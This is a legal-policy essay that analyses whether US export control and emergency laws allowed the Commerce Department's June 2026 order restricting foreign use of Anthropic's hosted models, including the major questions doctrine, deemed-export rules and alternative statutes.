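In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, a statute allowed the education secretary to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency, but the majority refused to read this as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. A year earlier, the justices had stopped the federal workplace safety agency from using its general power to ensure safe working conditions to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. Both statutes could have been read to allow these actions, but the majority in each case doubted that Congress would have granted so much power so indirectly.

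Justice Brett Kavanaugh has drawn from these cases four questions for judges to consider: whether the executive has suddenly found a new power in an old law, how it read the law before, whether the power fits the agency's usual work, and whether the law's wording is oblique. In a challenge to the June order, the first two mostly help the challenger, since Commerce had never before enforced export controls on access to a model. However, ECRA is only eight years old, and Congress wrote part of it with emerging technology in mind. The third helps Commerce, since restricting exports is BIS's usual work, although another part of the department tests models. The fourth depends on how naturally answering a prompt can be described as exporting something.

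A challenger would also have to show that the question is a major one. An 18-day restriction on two products from one company is small compared with $430 billion of student debt, so the challenger would do better to rely on the power Lutnick claimed as well as on how he used it. If he can require a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 by sending a letter, a later Secretary can probably do the same to any American model, and perhaps to other online software. Roberts reasoned this way in the tariff case, where he gave weight to the President's claim that he could set tariffs of any size, on any product, for any length of time.

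### The tariff ruling

That case, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). IEEPA lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat take many actions against foreign property, including to "regulate" its "importation". President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

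On February 20, 2026, the justices ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. All six agreed on the main reasons: a tariff is a tax, the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

The six justices who ruled against the tariffs disagreed over whether they needed the major questions doctrine to do so. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps on the Court. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He argued that the Court had never applied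 the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, because Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion in that field.

Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He wrote that a foreign affairs exemption "makes little sense when it comes to tariffs", since the government had admitted that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. He did not decide whether other foreign affairs powers should be exempt.

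Even the three justices who applied the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a protection for Congress's lawmaking power, so he thinks it may carry less force where the President has constitutional authority of his own over the subject. Barrett regards it as part of reading words in context. She objected that judges make policy themselves when they reject the most natural reading of a statute because they would prefer Congress to make the big decisions. Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's approach would cause chaos, because nobody has settled which presidential powers are "independent".

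No majority of the Court has said that the doctrine applies to export controls. A company challenging an order like Lutnick's would need five votes, and only three justices have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. The company would do better to argue from the ordinary meaning of ECRA than to rest its case on the doctrine.

The tariff ruling, *Learning Resources*, helps challengers less on ordinary meaning than the headlines suggested. Kagan counted 99 possible actions from combining IEEPA's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction. She found that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue, and that each lets the President penalise, restrict or control foreign commerce. A ban on foreigners using a product looks a lot like those 98. Nobody doubts that Congress lets Commerce restrict exports, but *Learning Resources* doesn't settle the disputed question of whether Anthropic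 exports something when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

Del Terzo applied Gorsuch's approach to export controls three months before the June order. He argued that a President has no power of his own to stop a private company selling its products abroad, so controls on civilian technology depend entirely on ECRA. For technology with clear military uses, he thought the President might have some independent authority as Commander in Chief. He also considered ECRA more specific than IEEPA, and so easier to defend. Anthropic's two models don't fit neatly into either category, since the same underlying model both does ordinary office work and finds ways to break into software.

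### Enforce the old law or write a new one?

People who want limits on the executive disagree about whether the law already contains them.

One camp thinks existing law already sets limits, if judges read it properly. The Harvard Law Review essay makes this kind of case, as does the customer who sued on June 23. The essay concludes that if letting someone use a hosted model is not a "release" of technology, Commerce lacked the authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. This position is attractive because Congress would not have to pass a new law, and a single ruling would bind this administration and the next.

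The weakness of a court challenge is that judges can only decide whether the power exists. They can't write the criteria for using it or decide how long an order should last. Commerce might have no authority over hosted models if the challenger won, and would have a broad power with few conditions, confirmed by a judicial opinion, if the challenger lost.

The other camp wants Congress to write a new statute, a position that doesn't require believing the June order was illegal. Rozenshtein found the legal framework behind the order at least "facially plausible", so he had little reason to expect judges to strike it down. He argued that if Washington means to turn access to frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Just Security reached a similar conclusion by looking at the Commerce Department's position. It warned that Commerce may be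 left with only one-off private orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Amodei and Anthropic also want a statute.

The proposals are still quite general. They would have Congress set criteria, require notice, limit how long an order lasts and provide for review, and Congress has done most of this in other fields:

- *Criteria.* Before blocking a foreign takeover of an American company, the President must have "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens national security. Amodei's suggested test for AI is a finding of unacceptable risk based on an outside assessment.
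- *Notice.* Congress could extend section 4713's rule for urgent action against suppliers to a Commerce Secretary who restricts a model.
- *Time limits.* One tariff statute allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a President seek a court order delaying a dangerous strike for 80 days, after which he had to report to Congress.
- *Review.* Congress could name a court and give it a deadline. It could also do the opposite, as it did for foreign takeovers, where it expressly barred judges from reviewing the President's findings and his decision to block a deal.

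The takeover example suggests that a new statute might not make courts stricter and could easily strengthen the executive. When judges blocked a ban on TikTok under IEEPA, Congress responded in 2024 with a law aimed at such apps, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Powers are also hard to take back. Roberts noted that Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an IEEPA emergency that the President wants to keep, and dozens are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. An expiry date in the statute would partly avoid this problem, since Congress would have to vote to keep the power.

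The European Union already has a dedicated law, the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The clearest contrast with the June order is in the procedure. The Commission must normally give its reasons and hear the provider first, though in an urgent case it can act before the hearing. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice. The Commission still has a good deal of discretion, however, because it may require a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate".

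### Objections

Supporters of executive control object that judges don't understand AI. The first camp has a good reply in the tariff opinion. Roberts conceded at the end of it that the justices claim "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs", but wrote that their job was only to decide what Congress had authorised. Similarly, a judge can decide what Congress meant by "export" without knowing how a jailbreak works. She does need to know what passes between Anthropic's servers and a user, but a competent lawyer can explain that in a few hours.

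The second camp has more trouble with technical disputes. If Congress let officials restrict only models that pose an unacceptable risk, companies would sue over whether the risk was unacceptable, and judges would have to hear arguments about how serious Amazon's bypass was. Under the APA, judges would ask whether the official had evidence and explained the decision, which is easier than deciding whether the official was right. Congress could make their task easier still by requiring an independent technical assessment before any restriction, or soon after an urgent one. Even then, judges would have to rule on technical disputes more often than they do now.

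Another objection is that Congress is too slow. In the tariff case, Gorsuch answered that lawmaking is slow by design. Laws need broad support to pass, so they tend to last, and people can plan around them. That is true, but it doesn't help an official who has just learned of a dangerous flaw and needs to act quickly. More practically, Congress can legislate for emergencies before they happen. It did so for suppliers in section 4713, and it could also make an urgent order lapse unless the Secretary justifies renewing it.

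Both chambers would have to pass these limits, and Congress's record on export controls is not encouraging. The previous export statute expired in 2001, and Congress took until 2018 to replace it. For those 17 years, as Del Terzo recounts, presidents kept the controls in force with emergency declarations under IEEPA. Anyone who says Commerce should wait for a proper statute ought to admit that the wait could be very long.

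The hardest objection to meet is that a narrow reading may leave a real danger with no legal answer. Suppose a hosted model could help a foreign intelligence service shut down power stations, its developer refused to withdraw it, and a court held that no statute covered hosted use. Roberts wrote that a statute should not be read as delegating every major power just because it deals with a serious problem. That may be right as a matter of interpretation, but the government would then have no statutory power to restrict access to the model, and the power stations would still be at risk.

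The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. The Commerce Department would have a much stronger claim to control the weights, and prosecutors could still charge anyone within their reach who used the model to break into computers. A developer faced with convincing evidence would usually cooperate. A ruling against the government also doesn't have to take effect immediately. When a district judge ordered the steel mills returned in 1952, the appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled.

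But some gap remains, and the *Youngstown* majority accepted a similar one. The Defense Secretary had sworn that a steel stoppage would quickly cut the production of weapons and ammunition for troops in Korea. The justices ruled for the companies anyway, and the steelworkers then struck for 53 days. People who favour legal limits must accept such disruption now and then, but the same limits stop an official from claiming that power when the danger is slight or imaginary. If judges stretched the word "export" to deal with one frightening model, the wider meaning would also cover a translation app, and only the Secretary's own finding about national security would protect the app's foreign users.

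An official who thinks the danger is real and the law unclear can at least act openly and ask Congress for authority. Lutnick acted by private letter, whereas Truman wrote to Congress the morning after he seized the steel mills and again twelve days later, saying it could reject the seizure. Congress did nothing, and Truman lost in court.

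## Whether export control law covers the use of a hosted model

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions of export law: section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which concerns emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence services. Neither mentions AI models or remote use. Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but he wrote that before the grounds were public, so he was not assessing these two provisions.

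Section 4817(b)(1), as reproduced by LegalFix, requires the Secretary to restrict the movement of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use "interim controls", and the statute's example, "informing a person that a license is required for export", fairly describes an is-informed letter.

Section 744.22(b), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's own text, lets the bureau tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for "specific" exports, reexports or in-country transfers. As Mayer Brown summarises the condition, there must be an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in a country of concern. (A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so the phrase does not refer to transfers inside the United States.)

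A judge testing the order against these provisions would have to decide whether export law covers models and whether answering a prompt exports the model. The judge would also have to decide whether the government must first identify the technology through a public process, and whether a rule about named countries can support a worldwide licence requirement. No court ruled on these questions while the order was in force.

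Suppose a Canadian software engineer in Toronto sends some code to Fable 5, which is running on a server in Virginia, and asks it to find the flaw. The model sends back an explanation and a short program that demonstrates the problem.

### Is the model software or technology?

Export law covers three kinds of item: physical goods, software and technology. According to Mayer Brown, ECRA defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary for the development, production or use of another item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". The blueprint for a turbine blade, for example, is technology. Computer programs are software, which the regulations divide into source code (the version programmers write and read) and object code (the version a computer runs).

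A frontier model does not fit clearly into either category, software or technology. It runs on a computer, as software does, but most of it consists of weights, which people did not write and cannot read. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new control on weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the control as a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS classified these weights as technology by giving them the code 4E091, in which E stands for technology, rather than a code with a D, which stands for software.

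The government can therefore argue that BIS had already treated a frontier model's weights as technology and had thought a worldwide licence requirement appropriate. But the rule applied to a model's weights, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not address whether models themselves are technology. The firm also notes that Lutnick's letter would be the first time Commerce had treated a model as the controlled item.

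The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the weights rule, and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS removed code 4E091 from the control list at the same time, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Export law can still cover weights, because an item that is not on the list can need a licence depending on who will use it or what for, and section 744.22 applies to "any item subject to the EAR".

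The difference between a model and its weights matters because the engineer in Toronto never receives the weights, so if they are the controlled item, she hasn't received it. The government has a stronger case if the item is "the model" in a looser sense, as a thing that answers questions, but then it has to show that the model meets the definition of technology. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use *something else*, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that other thing. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to systems like Fable 5.

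Anthropic had another possible argument under section 734.7 of the EAR, which the Harvard Law Review essay cites. That section exempts widely disseminated software, and Fable 5 had been on sale to the public since June 9. But nobody outside the company could get a copy of Fable 5, only use it, so it is hard to say that Anthropic had published it. The argument works better as a reply to the government. If letting people use Fable 5 amounts to releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the entire public three days before Lutnick wrote his letter. This reply does not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

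### Does answering a prompt export anything?

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The deemed export rule covers foreigners already in the country, but it applies only if there is a "release". A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them in speech or writing. Lutnick's letter, as quoted in the Harvard essay, covers both "sending or taking" the model abroad and "release of the model" to a foreign national.

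When the engineer uses the model, her prompt and its reply cross the border, but the model stays in Virginia. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its rules apply) that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. Over several opinions, BIS also took the view that a company exports nothing when it hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

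Mayer Brown adds a 2011 opinion and says that all three were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026 and that companies across the industry were relying on them. In January, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) still reported that BIS "does not consider the provision of cloud computing services to be exports". Five months later, Lutnick applied export law to what Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls "the mere usage" of a model.

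Because advisory opinions are not statutes, BIS can change the position it took in them. None of the three opinions concerned software that writes attack code on request. But an agency would normally acknowledge and explain dropping a position it has held since 2009, particularly when companies have organised their business around it. Mayer Brown reads Lutnick's letter as simply assuming that BIS already had authority over remote access.

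BIS had also given the word "release" a fairly narrow meaning. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. The engineer sees the answer to her question, but not the weights, architecture or source code of Fable 5.

Defenders of the order can point out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as physical goods. They can also argue that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and debate the technical merits later. Loveless sets out this case from an export lawyer's point of view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos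 But Major Questions Remain* reports that officials increasingly think access to advanced capabilities may itself be a strategically significant transfer of technology.

They may be right about the strategy, and emailing a blueprint abroad is an export even though nothing physical moves. But the recipient of that email gets the blueprint, while the engineer gets nothing comparable from Anthropic.

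The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's replies to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models in this way. If a rival can rebuild much of Fable 5 from its answers, selling those answers looks a little like gradually transferring the model.

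The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's outputs to object code. A skilled programmer can recover source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If handing over object code is not a release despite the chance of reverse engineering, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make answering a prompt a release.

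This reply works best for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. A bigger problem with the distillation argument is that it applies only to certain customers. It might justify restricting accounts that send millions of systematic queries, but it gives the government little basis for restricting an engineer who asks one question about one piece of code.

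### Treating the answer as the technology

The government's best reading treats the model's output, rather than the model, as the controlled technology. According to the Harvard essay, Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an individual output could itself be "technology" if it is information necessary to develop another item that the EAR control. Release would then be easy to establish, because the user clearly receives the output. This reading is also compatible with the old cloud opinions, in which BIS said there was no export only as long as the user received no controlled technology.

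Whether export controls apply then depends on what the model told her. If it explained that her company's billing software mishandles leap years, its answer is no more sensitive than a page from a programming textbook. If it set out a method for building tools that break into other people's computers, there is a serious argument that the controls apply. Since 2022 the control list has included some technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exemption for information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Much of the work that Anthropic's partners do with Mythos 5 would presumably qualify for the exemption, but the same text can serve as a bug report or a plan of attack, depending on who reads it.

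Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory well. The Harvard essay notes that he placed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or naming any controlled item that outputs would help someone develop. He kept to that wording afterwards. On June 26 he lifted the requirement for exporting "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" to listed organisations, as Axios quoted him, and the June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended it for "the Mythos or Fable models". In an ordinary APA case, a court cannot uphold an order on a theory that government lawyers offer but the official did not adopt at the time, though whether the APA applies here is disputed.

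The essay also objects that the outputs did not exist when the letter arrived, so Commerce would be controlling only potential access to them. This objection seems weaker, because every licence requirement applies to future shipments, and a company can need permission before it answers a certain kind of question.

The order's breadth is harder to defend on this theory. Most of what people ask Fable 5 to do, such as drafting a contract or fixing a spreadsheet, produces nothing anyone would call controlled technology. An order aimed at outputs would have to pick out the dangerous ones, which is roughly what Anthropic's classifiers were already doing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have meant only to address the models' offensive capabilities, without claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. That is a sensible guess about BIS's purpose, but the letter required a licence for any foreign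 use.

### What Congress and BIS have done about remote use

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would bring remote use into ECRA. The bill defines "remote access" as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location than the item. The Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill inserts "remote access" next to "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" throughout the statute. Most of these insertions would be redundant if remote use were already a kind of export.

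The engineer's prompt would probably fall under the House definition, if the model counts as an item at all. Moving to California would not change this, because she would still be using the model from outside Virginia. The Secretary would have to notify two congressional committees of planned regulations on remote access but would not need their approval.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced, is much narrower. It would cover only items on the control list, rented computing infrastructure, and users with ties to a short list of adversary countries such as China, and its authority would lapse after ten years. A Canadian asking Fable 5 about a bug would fall outside this version, both because she is Canadian and because she is using a finished service rather than renting machines. If Congress passed the Senate's text, Commerce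 would gain some power over remote access, but not enough to support another order like the one in June.

Neither version appears to have become law. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill's last action as its arrival in the Senate on January 13.

Mayer Brown, like Rozenshtein, takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked authority over remote access. But one chamber's vote is limited evidence, and although the bill's definition is wide enough to cover a chatbot, the members who voted for it may not have been thinking about models. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the House committee on China, which welcomed the bill as a way to stop adversaries using technologies such as AI chips through the cloud.

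Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries, and BIS addressed this with a new rule in November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export such chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity.

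BIS made the rule by amending the EAR and placed it in section 744.24, in the same group of end-use controls as the section Lutnick had cited. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The licence requirement still applies to the chips, and BIS did not declare that a Chinese company logging in from Shenzhen is receiving an export. Wiley Rein reads the rule as materially narrowing the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

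The rule goes furthest with chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving the restricted companies on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already serving them must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these earlier deployments contestable. BIS may have been unsure of its power over the service itself, because it proposed to withhold the next shipment of chips instead of penalising centres that continued the service.

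Five months after Lutnick claimed control over the remote use of a model, BIS regulated the remote use of chips through the hardware. This counts against the theory behind the June order, though not decisively. A rule about chips didn't have to settle the law on models, and the rule's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the goal as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Commerce could not use the same technique on Fable 5 in the example, because the chips in Virginia never left the country and there is no shipment to license.

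### The engineer moves to California, then downloads the weights

The table shows whether an export takes place in the engineer's case under three readings of the law. It does not show whether a licence is required, because that requirement needs a further legal basis.

| What she does | BIS's earlier cloud position | The June letter's reading: access releases the model | The answer itself is technology |
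|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the prompt from Toronto | No export | Export to Canada | Export if the answer contains controlled technology |
| Sends the same prompt from San Francisco | No export | Deemed export to Canada | Deemed export, on the same condition |
| Downloads the weights in Toronto | Export | Export | Export of the weights, whatever the answers contain |

The government's case is harder to make if she is in San Francisco. She and the server are then both in the United States, so only the deemed export rule can apply, and that rule covers only technology and source code. If Fable 5 is a program running as object code, the rule would not cover it even if Anthropic gave her a copy. The government would have to show that the model is technology and that using it reveals that technology to her.

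The theory about outputs is stronger in California, because the demonstration program that the model wrote for her is readable source code, which the deemed export rule expressly covers. Commerce would still have to show that this code was of a controlled kind. If she had a green card, she would not be a foreign person, and the same output would raise no export question.

If Anthropic let someone in Toronto download the weights, the download would be an export under each reading, because a copy of the model would leave the country. According to Wiley Rein, BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, so it matters little here whether weights are software or technology. The download would not be illegal merely because it was an export, since most exports need no licence. BIS has removed the entry for weights from the control list, so a licence requirement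 would have to come from somewhere else, such as a letter like Lutnick's.

If a foreign national downloads the weights in San Francisco, it matters whether they are classified as technology or object code, because only giving her technology would be a deemed export. The Harvard essay quotes Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and agrees that access to them is probably a release. The same reasoning applies to the foreign employees who handle weights at Anthropic.

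### Must the government identify the technology first?

Even if the government proved an export, its reliance on section 4817 would face a separate difficulty, because the Secretary's power there extends only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the President must lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify the technology, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. The technology must be essential to national security and, as CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows, must not already fall into certain categories of critical technology.

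The agencies have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would stop it spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period", in the text reproduced by FindLaw, so the public has a chance to object.

Congress insisted on this procedure as a substitute for a broader power. Bills introduced in 2017 would have given the government committee that reviews foreign investment a say over American companies' investments abroad. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that concerns about this idea led Congress to address the problem through a regular export control process, with several agencies and public comment.

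There is no public record that the government put Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models as a class through the process for identifying emerging technologies before June 12. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether he had complied with that process and, if not, what authority he claimed for bypassing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler later said that no interagency review was required (S&P Global), but he was contrasting is-informed letters with licence applications. Identifying an emerging technology is a different procedure, so he did not answer the members' question.

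The government can argue that interim controls exist because the full process is slow. Congress gave a letter as its example of an interim control, and a letter would be of little use in an emergency if Commerce first had to collect comments for several months. Commerce could add that it asked the public in 2018 how to identify emerging technologies, and that its list of candidate fields included artificial intelligence.

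The wording counts against this argument. The interim controls restrict technology that the agencies have already identified, so the natural sequence is to identify the technology, send letters in urgent cases, and then write the detailed regulation. The 2018 consultation did not amount to identifying a technology. Akin Gump notes that Commerce proposed no new controls in it and was asking for help with the criteria for identifying emerging technologies.

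The bureau's conduct also suggests that it regarded identification as necessary. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* describes how BIS stopped trying to sort technologies into the two categories, hoping to speed up identification and simplify the interagency review. BIS would have had less reason to speed up identification if the Secretary could skip it by letter.

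This looks like the weakest part of the government's case, but losing on section 4817 would not necessarily invalidate the order. Section 744.22 has no identification step. The House members also asked whether Lutnick was relying on section 4813(a)(15). That section, a general provision of ECRA about informing people that they need a licence, has no identification step either.

### A worldwide requirement from a rule about named countries

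Section 744.22 begins by barring anyone from exporting an item without a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is intended for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus any listed as a state sponsor of terrorism or as under a US embargo. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick used, lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notice, whether or not the exporter has that knowledge.

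Canada is not on any of these lists. A Chinese military intelligence office in Toronto would count only if BIS had specifically identified it, because the regulation covers users outside the named countries only if one of its paragraphs identifies them.

An important argument for the government is that products can be diverted from one country to another, so the danger doesn't depend on the first destination. A Russian agency could open an account through a front company in Toronto or borrow an existing one. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, the risk was arguably the same everywhere. BIS reasons similarly about chips. Because it thinks advanced chips may be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the November rule requires licences for sending them there, although none of these countries is on the military-intelligence lists. Mayer Brown accepts that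 the public record gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

But the chip rule also shows how a control based on diversion is normally written. BIS named five countries, published its reasons, and exempted companies headquartered in the United States on certain conditions, whereas Lutnick's requirement covered every country. According to the Harvard essay, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible, and Mayer Brown says that a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of use, is unprecedented. "Specific" exports is also hard to read as meaning all exports. If it were enough that some user somewhere might not be who he claims to be, the list of countries would barely limit the control.

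"Diversion" ordinarily means that someone who has received an item passes it on, so the word fits hosted access poorly. The engineer in Toronto has an answer from the model and a password. She could share either with a foreign spy, which is a real risk, but she has no copy of Fable 5 to divert.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a rule better suited to a service. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended its licensing rules to "specific activities of U.S. persons" in support of the same military intelligence users. BIS relied on separate provisions of ECRA for this control and kept it in a separate section of the EAR, 744.6. If Anthropic knowingly answered prompts for a Chinese military intelligence unit, officials could try to treat the help as prohibited support without having to establish that an answer is an export. Lutnick did not cite that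 section. If he had used it against particular accounts, the order would not have affected the engineer in either Toronto or San Francisco, unless officials had reason to think she was working for one of those military intelligence users.

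## Which other laws could be used to shut a model down

Export law applies only when a transaction involves a foreign person or crosses a border. If a hospital in Chicago uses Fable 5 on a server in Virginia and nobody involved is foreign, Commerce has nothing to license. Yet the official who phoned Anthropic on June 12 wanted everyone cut off, including users like that hospital. Four other statutes, and a set of Commerce rules made under one of them, could be considered as a legal basis. None of them plainly lets the executive order an American company to stop serving Americans in peacetime.

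| Law | What the executive may do | What must come first | Reach over an American company's American users | Review in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block or ban dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Doubtful, unless the government can show a foreign interest in the model | APA suit against the department that carries out the order |
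| Commerce's foreign-adversary technology rules | Ban the supply or use of technology tied to a listed adversary | A review of the case, a provisional decision and a chance to reply | Probably none for a US-built model, but wide for a Chinese or Russian one | APA suit |
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | A finding of defence need, and more findings before controlling civilian distribution of a material | Indirect, by taking up the company's capacity | APA suit, though the Act's regulations can skip the usual rulemaking steps |
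| Communications Act, section 606 | Close radio stations or wire communication facilities | A proclaimed emergency for radio, but war or a threat of war for wire | Possible in wartime, if a data centre counts as a wire facility | No review provision except a suit over compensation |
| Arms Export Control Act | Require a licence to export weapons and related services | Placing the item on the munitions list | None directly | Congress barred review of the listing |

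### Emergency economic powers

The tariff ruling left most of IEEPA's powers in place. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) places the statute at the centre of the modern American sanctions system. To use these powers, the President must declare an emergency concerning an "unusual and extraordinary threat" (*International Emergency Economic Powers*, U.S. Code). He can then regulate or prohibit the use of property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and almost any other dealing in it (*Presidential authorities*, U.S. Code).

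Some of these powers can be used quickly. Since 2001 the President has been able to block property while an investigation is still going on. He has to report to Congress immediately, but he doesn't need its approval. A company that obeys in good faith is shielded from liability, so Anthropic's paying customers could not collect damages from it for cutting them off.

Declaring the emergency would probably be easy. President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in 2015, his successors have kept it in force, and judges very rarely question such declarations. The government would find it much harder to show that a foreigner has an interest in Fable 5 when an American company runs it for an American hospital.

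Courts have read "any interest" broadly enough that it can cover property held by an American corporation. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois, while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. The charity argued that its property was American. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected that argument the following year, because the charity collected money to spend on people abroad, and those people had a beneficial interest in the money.

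A government lawyer could argue that Anthropic's foreign customers and investors, among them the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, have the "interest" in its property that IEEPA requires. This argument seems weak, because the interest would be only a subscription or a minority shareholding. Global Relief held nearly all its money for the benefit of foreigners, whereas a shareholder doesn't ordinarily own the company's property. If a small foreign stake were enough, IEEPA would cover most large American companies, and a judge would want some sign that Congress had intended this.

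IEEPA also contains an exemption that has caused the government to lose in court before. The President may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium of transmission. The statute's examples include posters, phonograph records and news wire feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

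A written answer from Fable 5 is information in the everyday sense, but the Treasury's sanctions regulations exclude from the exemption any material that does not exist when the parties make their deal. A model writes its answer only after the customer has signed up and asked. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept the Treasury's reading of the exemption. The exemption also leaves out exports controlled under two sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, so lawyers could dispute what that exclusion still covers.

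The exemption protects the engineer in Toronto better than the hospital in Chicago, because an answer sent from Virginia to Illinois is neither an import nor an export. The hospital would have to rely mainly on there being no foreign interest.

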